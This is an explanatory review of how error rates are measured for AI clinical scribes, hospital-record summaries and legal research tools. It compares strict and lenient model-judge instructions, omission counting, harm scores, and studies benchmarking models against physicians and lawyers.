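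## How much of an error rate comes from the way errors are counted?

Changing how errors are counted can raise the share of a scribe's notes found to contain an error from about a quarter to nearly all, even if the notes stay the same. Fox and colleagues showed this in a controlled experiment on part of their data.

### One set of suspected errors, two instructions

The researchers sampled 115 of their 565 notes, balancing the sample by product and source. The sample had 1,295 suspected errors, which Claude Opus 5 had already judged in the main study. It judged them again with the same notes, transcripts and settings but a different instruction.

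The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a suspected error whenever it could defend doing so or was uncertain. It could reject an error because the wording was a paraphrase, a standard abbreviation, a documentation convention or a justified clinical inference, or because the error was not clinically important. The lenient instruction described an informal reviewer about to sign the note and included the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Minor or arguable errors counted if a reasonable reviewer would want them corrected. "Strict" therefore means that the model needed more proof to count something as an error, which favours the scribe.

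| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error | Accepted errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) | 2.00 |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) | 8.90 |

Under the lenient instruction, Claude accepted all the errors it had accepted before and 902 more. The choice of model had a smaller effect, although GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction. Adding the second model and a tiebreak to Claude's verdicts raised the share of accepted errors by one percentage point, which could be due to chance. A buyer who hears that several AI models checked a product's notes therefore knows little about the resulting error rate without seeing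 the instruction.

The instruction also changed which errors counted. Claude and GPT-5.5 together accepted only 4.3 per cent of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review accepted 88.5 per cent. Under the strict procedure, the share of suspected errors accepted was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best, compared with only 1.2 times under the lenient instruction. Scribe A had the lowest share both times, but Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

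### Why neither figure is the true error rate

The strict review counts doubtful cases as correct, so it misses some real errors. The lenient review counts some documentation practices as errors even though they may never affect a patient. Neither includes errors the original search missed. The lenient figure also isn't an upper limit because GPT-5.5 accepted more errors than Claude under the strict instruction and might do so under the lenient one.

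The 13 rejected errors that clinicians judged to be real suggest that the strict count is much too low, at least for important errors. They came from a pool of 1,697 that the models had rated as highly important but rejected. In one case, the doctor had described the kind of rash that suggests meningitis, and the note recorded it as the patient's rash. In another, the note turned a doctor's speculation and a patient's ambiguous "yes" into a confirmed list of current medication. If even half of the 1,697 were real, they would outnumber the 618 findings that Fox and colleagues counted, but 13 cases are a small sample.

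A separate check of ten rejected omissions had the opposite result. The physician on the research team could judge eight of them and agreed with the rejection each time. This could be because omissions are more debatable, but the questions also differed, and people's verdicts, like a model's, may depend on a question's wording. The clinicians judged whether each of the 13 important errors was a genuine documentation failure. The physician judged whether the study should have counted each of the ten omissions, and usually saw only an excerpt of the note.

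In Henry Bergman and colleagues' study, an automated reviewer found an error rate of 24.4 per cent, while unaided clinicians reviewing the same notes found 6.2 per cent. The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both may have happened.

This result differs from the one for the 13 rejected errors, where clinicians accepted more than the models did, but the tasks also differed. Bergman's clinicians had to find errors themselves, whereas the clinicians in the study of three scribes received each suspected error with the supporting quotations. Recognising an error is easier than finding one, but being shown a suspected error may also encourage people to agree that it is one.

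Asking more clinicians doesn't necessarily settle whether an error is genuine. In another preprint by Bergman's group, which Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Is a reasonable inference an error?

Much of the disagreement is about statements that nobody made in the consultation but that a clinician might reasonably infer. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that counting every such statement as a hallucination penalises good clinical writing. The authors work for the research group of Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, so they benefit from a standard that gives lower error rates.

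In one study, a language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts, and two versions of an automated judge checked each claim in the notes. The literal version flagged anything the transcript did not explicitly state, and found an average hallucination rate of 35.2 per cent. The other version accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and medically reasonable inferences, and found a rate of 9.1 per cent. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4 per cent.

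The change of instruction does not explain the whole fall, because the more permissive judge could also consult medical terminology databases and looked for support in all four sections of the facts taken from the transcript. The match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones. Vachhani and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the annotators agreed on individual claims.

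The paper prints one transcript and its note in full. The patient has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen almost every day. The literal judge flagged all five entries below, and the permissive judge accepted them.

| In the transcript | In the note | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea but no vomiting | "Nausea without emesis" | Same meaning |
| Takes Zestril | Takes lisinopril | Same drug |
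| Symptoms that fit an ulcer, and an order for tests | Peptic ulcer disease | Plausible, but too certain |
| Nothing about how the patient looked | "Alert, in no acute distress" | An observation that nobody reported |
| No mention of a referral | Consider a referral if symptoms persist | A plan that the doctor did not make |

The literal judge was clearly wrong about the synonym and the drug name. If reviewers judged doctors' notes that literally, they would find errors in nearly every competent one. Moramarco and colleagues found that even general practitioners sometimes mark a colleague's sensible inference as incorrect.

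However, the permissive judge was too lenient on the last two entries. A doctor who writes "in no acute distress" has seen the patient, but the model had only a transcript. The judge's rules allow the phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal, and the printed transcript contains none. The referral may be medically appropriate, but a colleague who reads it will assume the doctor decided on it.

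The same note calls the patient 54 years old, although nobody gives an age in the transcript. It also records a smoking history of 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. Medical knowledge can justify replacing "vomiting" with "emesis", but not adding an amount of smoking that the patient never gave.

A better rule would accept any rewording that keeps the meaning, and count an entry as an error if it attributes to the doctor an observation or decision that the source does not show. Diagnoses are the hardest entries to judge. A scribe could reasonably write "suspected peptic ulcer" for this patient, since the doctor talked about ulcers, stopped the ibuprofen and ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but stating the disease as a fact goes further than the doctor did.

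### Why omissions make up 23 per cent of errors in one study and 86 per cent in another

Omissions are even more sensitive to the method of counting, because reviewers must first decide what the note should have contained. The studies of AI-written notes disagree widely:

| Study | Omissions as a share of errors | How reviewers looked for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | Experts used a list of key elements for each case |
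| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | Reviewers used lists of key elements |
| Biro and colleagues | 83% and 54% (two products) | Residents checked notes of scripts they had read aloud |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | Language models ran twelve searches and rejected most suspicions |

Some of this spread is real, because the residents in the study by Biro and colleagues judged both products in the same way and the shares still differed by 29 percentage points. But a share also depends on how many other errors there are, so a product whose notes contain few invented details will have a high share of omissions even if it leaves out no more than its competitors.

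Clinicians can disagree about which facts in a consultation are relevant. In *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), two clinicians independently listed the facts in the same ten PriMock57 consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7 per cent of the first clinician's items, but the first clinician's lists contained only 78.3 per cent of the second's. The gap was about as large for items the second clinician considered critical.

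They also disagreed about which details were important. In a consultation about a swollen elbow, the patient had first noticed the problem in the shower. One clinician classed this detail as critical and the other as irrelevant. A peanut allergy was "non-critical" to one and "irrelevant" to the other. If a scribe left out the shower detail, the first clinician would report a serious omission and the second would report no error.

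This helps explain why the five practitioners who reviewed the PriMock57 doctors' notes agreed so poorly on omissions. Moramarco and colleagues also compared the wording of the omissions different practitioners listed. The overlap was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two practitioners who both reported four omissions may have meant different ones.

Savkov and colleagues then had one clinician write checklists for 20 real consultations and three others use them to review computer-written notes. The three reviewers' agreement on the number of omissions was 0.97, compared with 0.37 among the five practitioners who had worked without a checklist in the earlier study. Even with the checklists, agreement on importance was only 0.52. The two studies used different consultations and reviewers, so the checklists may not account for all of the difference between them.

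Reviewers who share a checklist also agree partly because one clinician has decided for all of them. If that clinician overlooks a fact, all the reviewers will overlook it too. The reviewers later listened to the recordings and changed 3.9 per cent of their verdicts on whether statements in the notes were correct, mostly from "incorrect" to "correct". Making the list for a ten-minute consultation also took a clinician about an hour.

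**Facts recorded elsewhere in the note.** If a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the plan but leaves the allergy section empty, a reviewer who reads the whole note may decide that nothing is missing. A reviewer who checks the allergy section will reasonably report an omission, since a colleague in a hurry may look only there.

Fox and colleagues used a language model to examine why their procedure had rejected 40 suspected omissions. In 10 cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Another 26 were rejected on relevance, because the fact was unimportant or not needed in that kind of note. The model classified only three rejections as mistaken. In an earlier trial with 15 cases, it found no facts recorded elsewhere, so the share of 10 in 40 is quite uncertain.

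The types of error found depend partly on what reviewers look for. Reviewers who check a note against a list of key elements tend to notice when one is missing, but the list is less helpful for finding invented sentences, which match nothing on it. Kernberg and Anderson both used such lists, which probably raised the share of errors that were omissions. By contrast, only one of the eleven targeted searches in the study of three scribes looked specifically for omissions.

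The models in that study also accepted 6.1 per cent of the suspected omissions from this search, compared with 24.6 per cent of suspected fabrications. A reviewer can usually check a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge what belongs in the note to confirm an omission. If the models had accepted both at the same rate, omissions would have made up about 44 per cent of all findings instead of 23 per cent. The low share of omissions is therefore poor evidence that newer scribes leave out less.

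### Three incompatible results from the PriMock57 consultations

Three studies used the PriMock57 consultations and published results that appear to conflict.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Moramarco and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | GPT-4 | Doctors and older language models | Three commercial scribes |
| What the writers worked from | Typed transcripts | Doctors: the consultation; models: automatic transcripts | Transcripts or replayed audio |
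| Part of the note reviewed | All of it | The subjective part | All of it |
| Reviewers | Two doctors per note, with a senior clinician to settle disagreements | Five practitioners, whose counts were averaged | Language models with a strict instruction |
| Result | 1.47% of sentences were hallucinations | Doctors: 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note | 43.4% of notes had an error of any kind |

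Comparisons within a study are the most informative because the same review standard applies to everything in it. A reader can compare GPT-4's error rates under different prompts. A reader can also compare the doctors' error rates with those of the older language models, after allowing for the models' faulty transcripts.

Even after conversion to the same units, the studies' error rates aren't comparable, because the reviewers used different rules and read different parts of the notes. This applies, for example, to GPT-4's 0.42 hallucinations per note and the doctors' 1.3 incorrect statements.

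Comparing the scribes with the doctors can mislead because the result depends on the review standard. The doctors' notes had an average of 5.2 incorrect statements and omissions. The sample of 115 scribe notes had 1.17 errors per note under the strict procedure, less than a quarter of the doctors' figure, but 8.90 under the lenient review, about 70 per cent more than the doctors' figure.

Neither announcement would be justified, because the sample includes consultations from outside PriMock57, one mistake can be counted several times in both scribe figures, and nobody has reviewed the doctors' notes using either instruction.

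### What a fair comparison with clinicians requires

The scribe and the clinician should document the same consultations, because some are much harder to document than others. In the study of three scribes, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5 to 43.4 per cent depending on where the consultations came from. If one writer gets the easier consultations, even a perfect review of the notes could not correct for that.

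Both writers should also have the same information, so if the doctor can see the patient's record, the scribe should too. What the doctor sees but doesn't say aloud is harder to match. Reviewers could watch a video of the visit, and the doctor could list any unspoken findings right afterwards so that reviewers don't mistake them for inventions.

Reviewers should not know who wrote each note. Removing the author's name may not be enough, because a reviewer might still recognise a person's shorthand. One of the PriMock57 doctors, for example, began a note with "3/7 hx of diarrhea", meaning a three-day history. Using the same headings in every note and expanding abbreviations would help, if someone checks that the editing hasn't changed the content.

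The same reviewers should then apply the same written standard to both sets of notes. It should specify how to treat inferences, facts recorded under another heading and missing details of doubtful relevance. Because no single standard is correct, studies could sensibly report results under both a strict and a lenient one. If the scribe makes fewer errors under both, the conclusion is fairly safe. If the ranking changes, as it did for Scribes B and C, the data do not show which is better.

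The denominators should match as well. The share of notes with at least one error is the same whether those notes have one error each or ten, so a study should also report distinct errors per note.

Major errors should be counted separately, using the same definition for people and models. Moramarco and colleagues called an error critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability, while Fox and colleagues asked whether it would plausibly change clinical action or safety. Even with one definition, more than one person should grade severity. Two clinicians graded different samples of the scribes' errors. Where they disagreed with the automated grades, one always rated the error as more serious and the other always rated it as less serious, though never by more than one grade.

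The results need confidence intervals that allow for several notes coming from the same consultation. Even without that allowance, the strict rate of 27.8 per cent in the sample of 115 notes has an interval from 20.5 to 36.6 per cent. If the notes were independent, a study would need about 290 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20 and 30 per cent. Pairing the two notes from each consultation could reduce that number, but the 57 consultations in PriMock57 would probably still be too few.

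## How do models and physicians compare in summarising hospital records?

Language models leave out more than physicians do when summarising hospital records, but they invent facts about as often. In two studies that counted errors in summaries by both, the models made between 60 and 86 per cent more errors than the physicians, mostly because they left out more. The results of these two studies agree much more closely than those for consultation notes.

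### A long source that may be wrong

An AI scribe works from a single conversation, but a discharge summary, which informs a patient's next doctors about a hospital stay, draws on days or weeks of notes by many people. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that one patient's record can contain hundreds to thousands of notes. About 80 per cent of the record is free text, which clinicians search by hand for the facts they need, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Steinkamp and colleagues found that much of this text is repetition, so the main difficulty is selecting the few facts that the next doctor needs.

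The notes can also contradict each other. A diagnosis that doctors suspected on Monday and ruled out on Wednesday may still appear in Thursday's note because someone copied it. Even a single note can contain outdated plans. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) describe a GPT-4 summary that gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice. That was the plan when one doctor handed over to another, but the final decision was that the patient could safely go home.

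A model that accurately copies a wrongly listed drug from a note adds no new error, but it still passes the wrong information to the next doctor. Grattan and colleagues found that such errors are common in copied text. Repetition can make them more convincing, because a false allergy in ten notes looks well supported even if it was copied into nine of them from the first. A physician who treated the patient may know that the entry is wrong, but a model can detect the error only if something else in the record contradicts it.

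Most published error rates leave out these inherited errors because reviewers only check whether the summary matches the record. As with consultation notes, reviewers can also count it as an error when a physician adds something learned at the bedside.

### Two studies that counted errors

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, studied 100 stays of three to six days at a San Francisco university hospital. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes, and the researchers took the physician's version from the record. Two hospital physicians independently checked both versions against the notes without knowing which was which. One of the researchers also worked for Ambience Healthcare, which makes AI documentation software.

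Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested newer models at a hospital in Shiyan, China. When a patient arrives there with acute poisoning, a senior physician writes a record of the first ward round that combines colleagues' earlier notes. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the same record for 256 past patients using only the earlier notes. Three senior emergency physicians then assessed the models' records and the originals, also without knowing who or what had written them.

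| Errors per document | Physicians, San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians, Shiyan | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

An inaccuracy here is a fact from the source that the writer got wrong, such as a date. Omissions account for about four fifths of the gap between each model and the physicians.

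Length probably explains part of this gap. The reviewers in San Francisco rated GPT-4 Turbo's narratives as more concise than the physicians' (4.01 against 3.70 out of 5) but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). Prompting for more detail might reduce the omissions, as new writing rules did in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, but it would probably make the summaries longer.

The small differences in hallucinations could easily be due to chance, and the physicians' figures may be too high. In San Francisco, the researchers removed notes about the discharge from the material that reviewers used, so a fact the physician learned on the last day could look invented. In Shiyan, the senior physicians had presumably learned things on the ward round that were not in the earlier notes. But some of their unsupported statements were real errors, such as a record that listed blood-pressure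 drugs as given when the patient had not received them.

The senior physician's record in Shiyan also includes a differential diagnosis (a list of other possible causes), a treatment plan and a prognosis, so the models had to supply some clinical judgement as well as summarise. DeepSeek scored 24.14 out of 25 for quality, slightly above the physicians' 23.86, even though its records contained almost twice as many errors. Its advantage came from the differential diagnosis and the prognosis.

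Several of the statistical test results that Zhu and colleagues report in the Chinese study do not match the averages and counts in their tables. These mismatches probably don't change the conclusion, because the gap in total errors is large, but they lower confidence in the paper's finer comparisons.

### What quality ratings add

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 1,500 past cases to write the notes that emergency doctors pass to the ward when they admit a patient. Three emergency physicians then rated the model's notes and physicians' notes for 50 patients. For correctness, the model averaged 4.52 out of 5 and the physicians 4.90. For patient safety, the model averaged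 4.06 and the physicians 4.50.

Hallucinations explain little of this gap, since the raters considered the few they found nearly harmless. Missing information and faulty reasoning were more serious. The three raters had helped to design the note and correct the training data, and some of their co-authors worked for Abstractive Health, which helped to develop the system. Any bias from these ties would more likely have favoured the model, so its lower scores are fairly credible.

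Hartman and colleagues also used automated scores, which gave the opposite result. On one measure of overlapping word pairs, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' 0.088. But this measure compares each note with a corrected reference note, and the model had been trained on corrected notes of the same kind, so its higher score mainly shows that it had learned the expected wording.

In the other 2024 study, Van Veen and colleagues adapted language models to medical text through extra training or examples in the prompt. The best model's summaries were at least as good as those of medical experts and contained fewer fabrications. But the models summarised radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients, which are much shorter than a hospital record. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cautions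 that the result may not apply to discharge reports. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, note that hallucinations and other errors become more prominent as the source and the summary get longer.

Later studies of discharge summaries have mostly found that models do somewhat worse than physicians. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a drafting tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 100 admissions in New York. Some of the authors worked for Epic. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the physicians' drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

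A larger comparison gave closer results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) used Epic's tool with GPT-4o to summarise 292 stays at a Dutch university hospital in April 2025. The model's and physicians' summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The model's were less complete, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 against 5.0, and shorter, averaging 124 words against 204.

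Mehri and colleagues report that the raters found no hallucinations. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the raters could not see the full patient record. The equal median scores for correctness have the same limitation.

Takayama and colleagues ran a small randomised trial in Kyoto in early 2025, using six simulated records of eye patients. Discharge summaries that clinicians wrote alone averaged 6.9 out of 10, unedited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, averaged 6.0, and drafts that clinicians had edited averaged 7.8. In the main analysis, neither set of drafts differed significantly from the summaries clinicians wrote alone. The 48 unedited drafts came from only six records, with the model's randomness set to zero, so many were probably near-duplicates. The model was already old when the trial was published in October 2026.

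### Error rates without a physician's version

Other studies measured only the model's errors, so they cannot show whether a physician would have done better. Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise one note from each of 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42 per cent of the summaries and omissions in 47 per cent, and only 33 per cent had no errors. The researchers used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 as Asgari and colleagues, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

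The study's method also raised the hallucination rate. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes to protect patients' privacy, which also removed some medical information. GPT-4 sometimes filled these gaps with guesses, and the researchers attributed 15 of the 48 hallucinations to this. Another 11 were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged, an error that could happen just as easily with a complete note.

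A more recent pilot had a much lower rate. In the summer of 2025, Stanford (2026) tested an AI system that drafts discharge summaries for its hospital physicians. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and that physicians included some of its text in 57 per cent of 384 discharges. Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries* reports that physicians giving feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25 per cent, inaccuracies in 20 per cent and hallucinations in 2 per cent.

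The fall from 42 to 2 per cent doesn't measure progress between the two models, because the Stanford physicians gave feedback during their ordinary work, whereas two reviewers in the emergency study searched each summary section by section. But physicians who know their patients can sometimes recognise an error that the model copied from the record and that reviewers with only the notes would accept.

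An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues reports a less favourable result for Epic's Inpatient Insights, a tool already built into hospital records to summarise a patient's notes for staff. They evaluated it in a system of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts and flagged 11.79 per cent as hallucinations. An average summary had about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged.

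The detector's accuracy is uncertain. Physicians checked its verdicts on 295 facts and disagreed with nine, or about 3 per cent. At the same rate of disagreement across the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9 per cent if every disagreement were a false alarm and about 15 per cent if every one were a missed hallucination. This range may be too narrow, because the 295 facts came from only five summaries.

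The tool used an average of only 5.8 per cent of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. A tool can reasonably skip notes that repeat what others contain, and the published figures do not include a count of important omissions, which would show whether it skipped too much. When the tool summarised the same material twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs, so someone who checks one version learns little about the accuracy of the next.

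### Why frequent errors can have a low average harm score

The studies in San Francisco and Shiyan and the study of emergency visits rated potential harm on nearly the same scale, adapted from one by a US health agency. It runs from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). A score of 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 means the patient might need extra treatment, and 4 means potential for permanent harm. Reviewers judged what an error could do if nobody corrected it, not what happened to the patient.

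| | Physicians, San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians, Shiyan | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm per error | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Average harm per document | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Documents scoring 4 or more | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2 of 256 | 5 of 256 | 8 of 256 |

The average is low because most errors concern details that would rarely change a patient's care. In the emergency study, for example, GPT-4 sometimes added advice on when to return to hospital that the doctor had not written. Errors in that study scored only 0.57 on average. In San Francisco and Shiyan, the models' individual errors were no worse than the physicians', but the models made more of them, which probably explains their higher averages per document.

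An average can also hide rare, severe errors. If 98 errors score 1 and two score 7, the average is 1.12, the same as if 88 scored 1 and 12 scored 2, but only the first set includes errors that could kill someone. The scores are also only ranks. A possible death is not seven times as bad as an inconvenience, so the average has no clear meaning as a measure of harm to patients.

The average safety scores for the handoff notes look close, at 4.06 for the model and 4.50 for physicians. But physician reviewers gave the second-worst safety rating in 11 of 150 assessments of the model's notes and in only one assessment of the physicians' notes. In the Dutch comparison, although the medians were equal, both reviewers said they would not trust nine of the model's summaries for routine care, and they rejected none of the physicians' summaries.

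Averaging reviewers' scores can also hide severe errors. In the San Francisco study, six of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, but only one whole summary did, probably because one reviewer noticed an error that the other missed, which lowered the summary's average score. Ten of these 11 errors were omissions and none was a hallucination, but in consultation notes, hallucinations were more often severe than omissions.

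The most serious error in the emergency study was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", although the patient had a migraine. The gap existed only because the hospital had removed text for privacy, so the error is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

It is uncertain whether models make more severe errors than physicians. Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in the number of high-harm records, but a standard test on their counts of 5, 8 and 2 gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could explain the difference. In San Francisco, models and physicians made almost the same number of severe errors. The Stanford physicians reported no potential for severe harm in 100 summaries, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent.

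Settling this would take much larger studies. If 1 per cent of physicians' summaries and 2 per cent of a model's contained a severe error, researchers would need about 2,300 independent summaries of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The New York hospital where Hartman and colleagues tested handoff notes admits about 21,000 emergency patients a year, so a difference of one severe error per 100 notes would affect about 210 of them.

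## How do models and people compare in legal research and data extraction?

In published tests, AI tools have outscored lawyers on most of the legal tasks that both attempted, largely because the lawyers left more out. Models omitted more than people did when working with hospital records. In data extraction (copying specified facts from documents into a form or table), models have agreed with human teams on about nine items in ten in some studies and fewer in others. These studies rarely score a person working alone on the same items, so they do not show whether models or people make fewer errors.

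### How a research tool can cite a real case for the wrong point

Legal publishers try to avoid closed-book answers by using *retrieval-augmented generation*, which gives the model something to read first:

1. Software searches a database of cases, statutes and commentary for passages that resemble the question in wording or meaning.
2. It adds the best matches to the prompt, together with the question.
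3. The language model writes an answer from these passages and cites them.

The search can retrieve a passage that resembles the question but doesn't apply, for example because it comes from another state or from a decision that a higher court has since overturned. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which a different judge had decided, probably because the search matched the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge".

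The model can also misread the right document. A court's opinion usually sets out the facts, both sides' arguments and earlier rulings before the court's own decision, the *holding*. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of its holding. In another answer, it presented a defendant company's announcement as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

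AI scribes make a similar mistake when they record a patient's account as a doctor's finding. In law, such errors are harder to notice than an invented case, because the link works and the case exists. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true at best in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

### The first test of commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the tools' answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption about the law.

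The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. This definition differs from the one for clinical notes. A tool that faithfully summarised an overturned case would count as hallucinating, because its answer would be wrong about the current law. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, did not address the question or cited nothing for its main claims.

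| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the publisher's own guidance articles, hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it gave so few complete answers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced.

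Westlaw's answers were about twice as likely as those of Lexis+ AI to contain a hallucination, probably partly because they were longer. They averaged 350 words, 1.6 times the Lexis+ AI average of 219.

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). The comparison suggests that retrieval helps, but the researchers also told GPT-4 "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which may have led to more guesses.

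These rates are out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and the underlying models are now several generations old. The questions were also designed to cover known weaknesses, so the rates in everyday research could have been lower even then. No lawyers answered the 202 questions, so the test has no human baseline.

In a later randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six tasks with the retrieval tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. Students could correct the tools' output before their work was judged, so the trial does not measure the error rate of either tool on its own.

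### Lawyers and tools on the same tasks

The most detailed scores for lawyers come from the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Large law firms supplied questions, documents and reference answers. Independent lawyers answered the questions as ordinary paid work, without knowing it was a test. They had two weeks and received the same instructions as the AI tools.

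| Task | Questions | Lawyers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1% | 72.7 to 94.8% (four tools) |
| Summarising a document | 20 | 50.3% | 58.9 to 77.2% (four tools) |
| Analysing a court transcript | 30 | 53.7% | 64.8 and 77.8% (two tools) |
| Extracting text or data | 30 | 71.1% | 64.0 to 75.1% (four tools) |
| Writing a chronology | 10 | 80.2% | 66.9 to 80.2% (three tools) |
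| Amending contracts and explaining changes | 20 | 79.7% | 53.6 and 65.0% (two tools) |
| Researching company filings | 100 | 70.1% | 55.2% (one tool) |

All the tools beat the lawyers on the first three tasks. On extraction, the best tool led by four points, which is within the margins of error. The lawyers did clearly better on contract changes. In one example, someone had added a single clause to a licence agreement. The lawyers found it easily, but one tool could not tell the old text from the new, and the other flagged many changes that nobody had made.

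The scores mostly measure completeness. Vals AI divided each reference answer into elements, and a language model checked whether each response included them. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, the lawyers correctly answered yes but did not add, as all the tools did, that the other party sometimes had time to fix the breach. A client might want that detail, but a lawyer who knew the client's purpose might also have included it. A response with every expected element could still contain an invented one, so a score of 94.8 per cent does not mean an error rate of 5.2 per cent.

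In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* added legal research, with 200 questions about US law. Lawyers from an American firm answered them and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the sources for 40 per cent and presentation for 10 per cent.

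The lawyers scored 69 per cent overall, and the four AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent. For accuracy alone, the products scored 78 to 81 per cent. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that the lawyers scored 71 per cent. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product, was as accurate as the specialised ones (80 per cent) but scored an average of six points lower for its sources. The three specialised products did much worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

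The report's figures for the tools' lead over the lawyers are inconsistent. Vals AI found that the tools beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. These results imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the tools, but the report's totals show a lead of 5 to 9 points. At least one of these figures must be wrong or have been calculated differently, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

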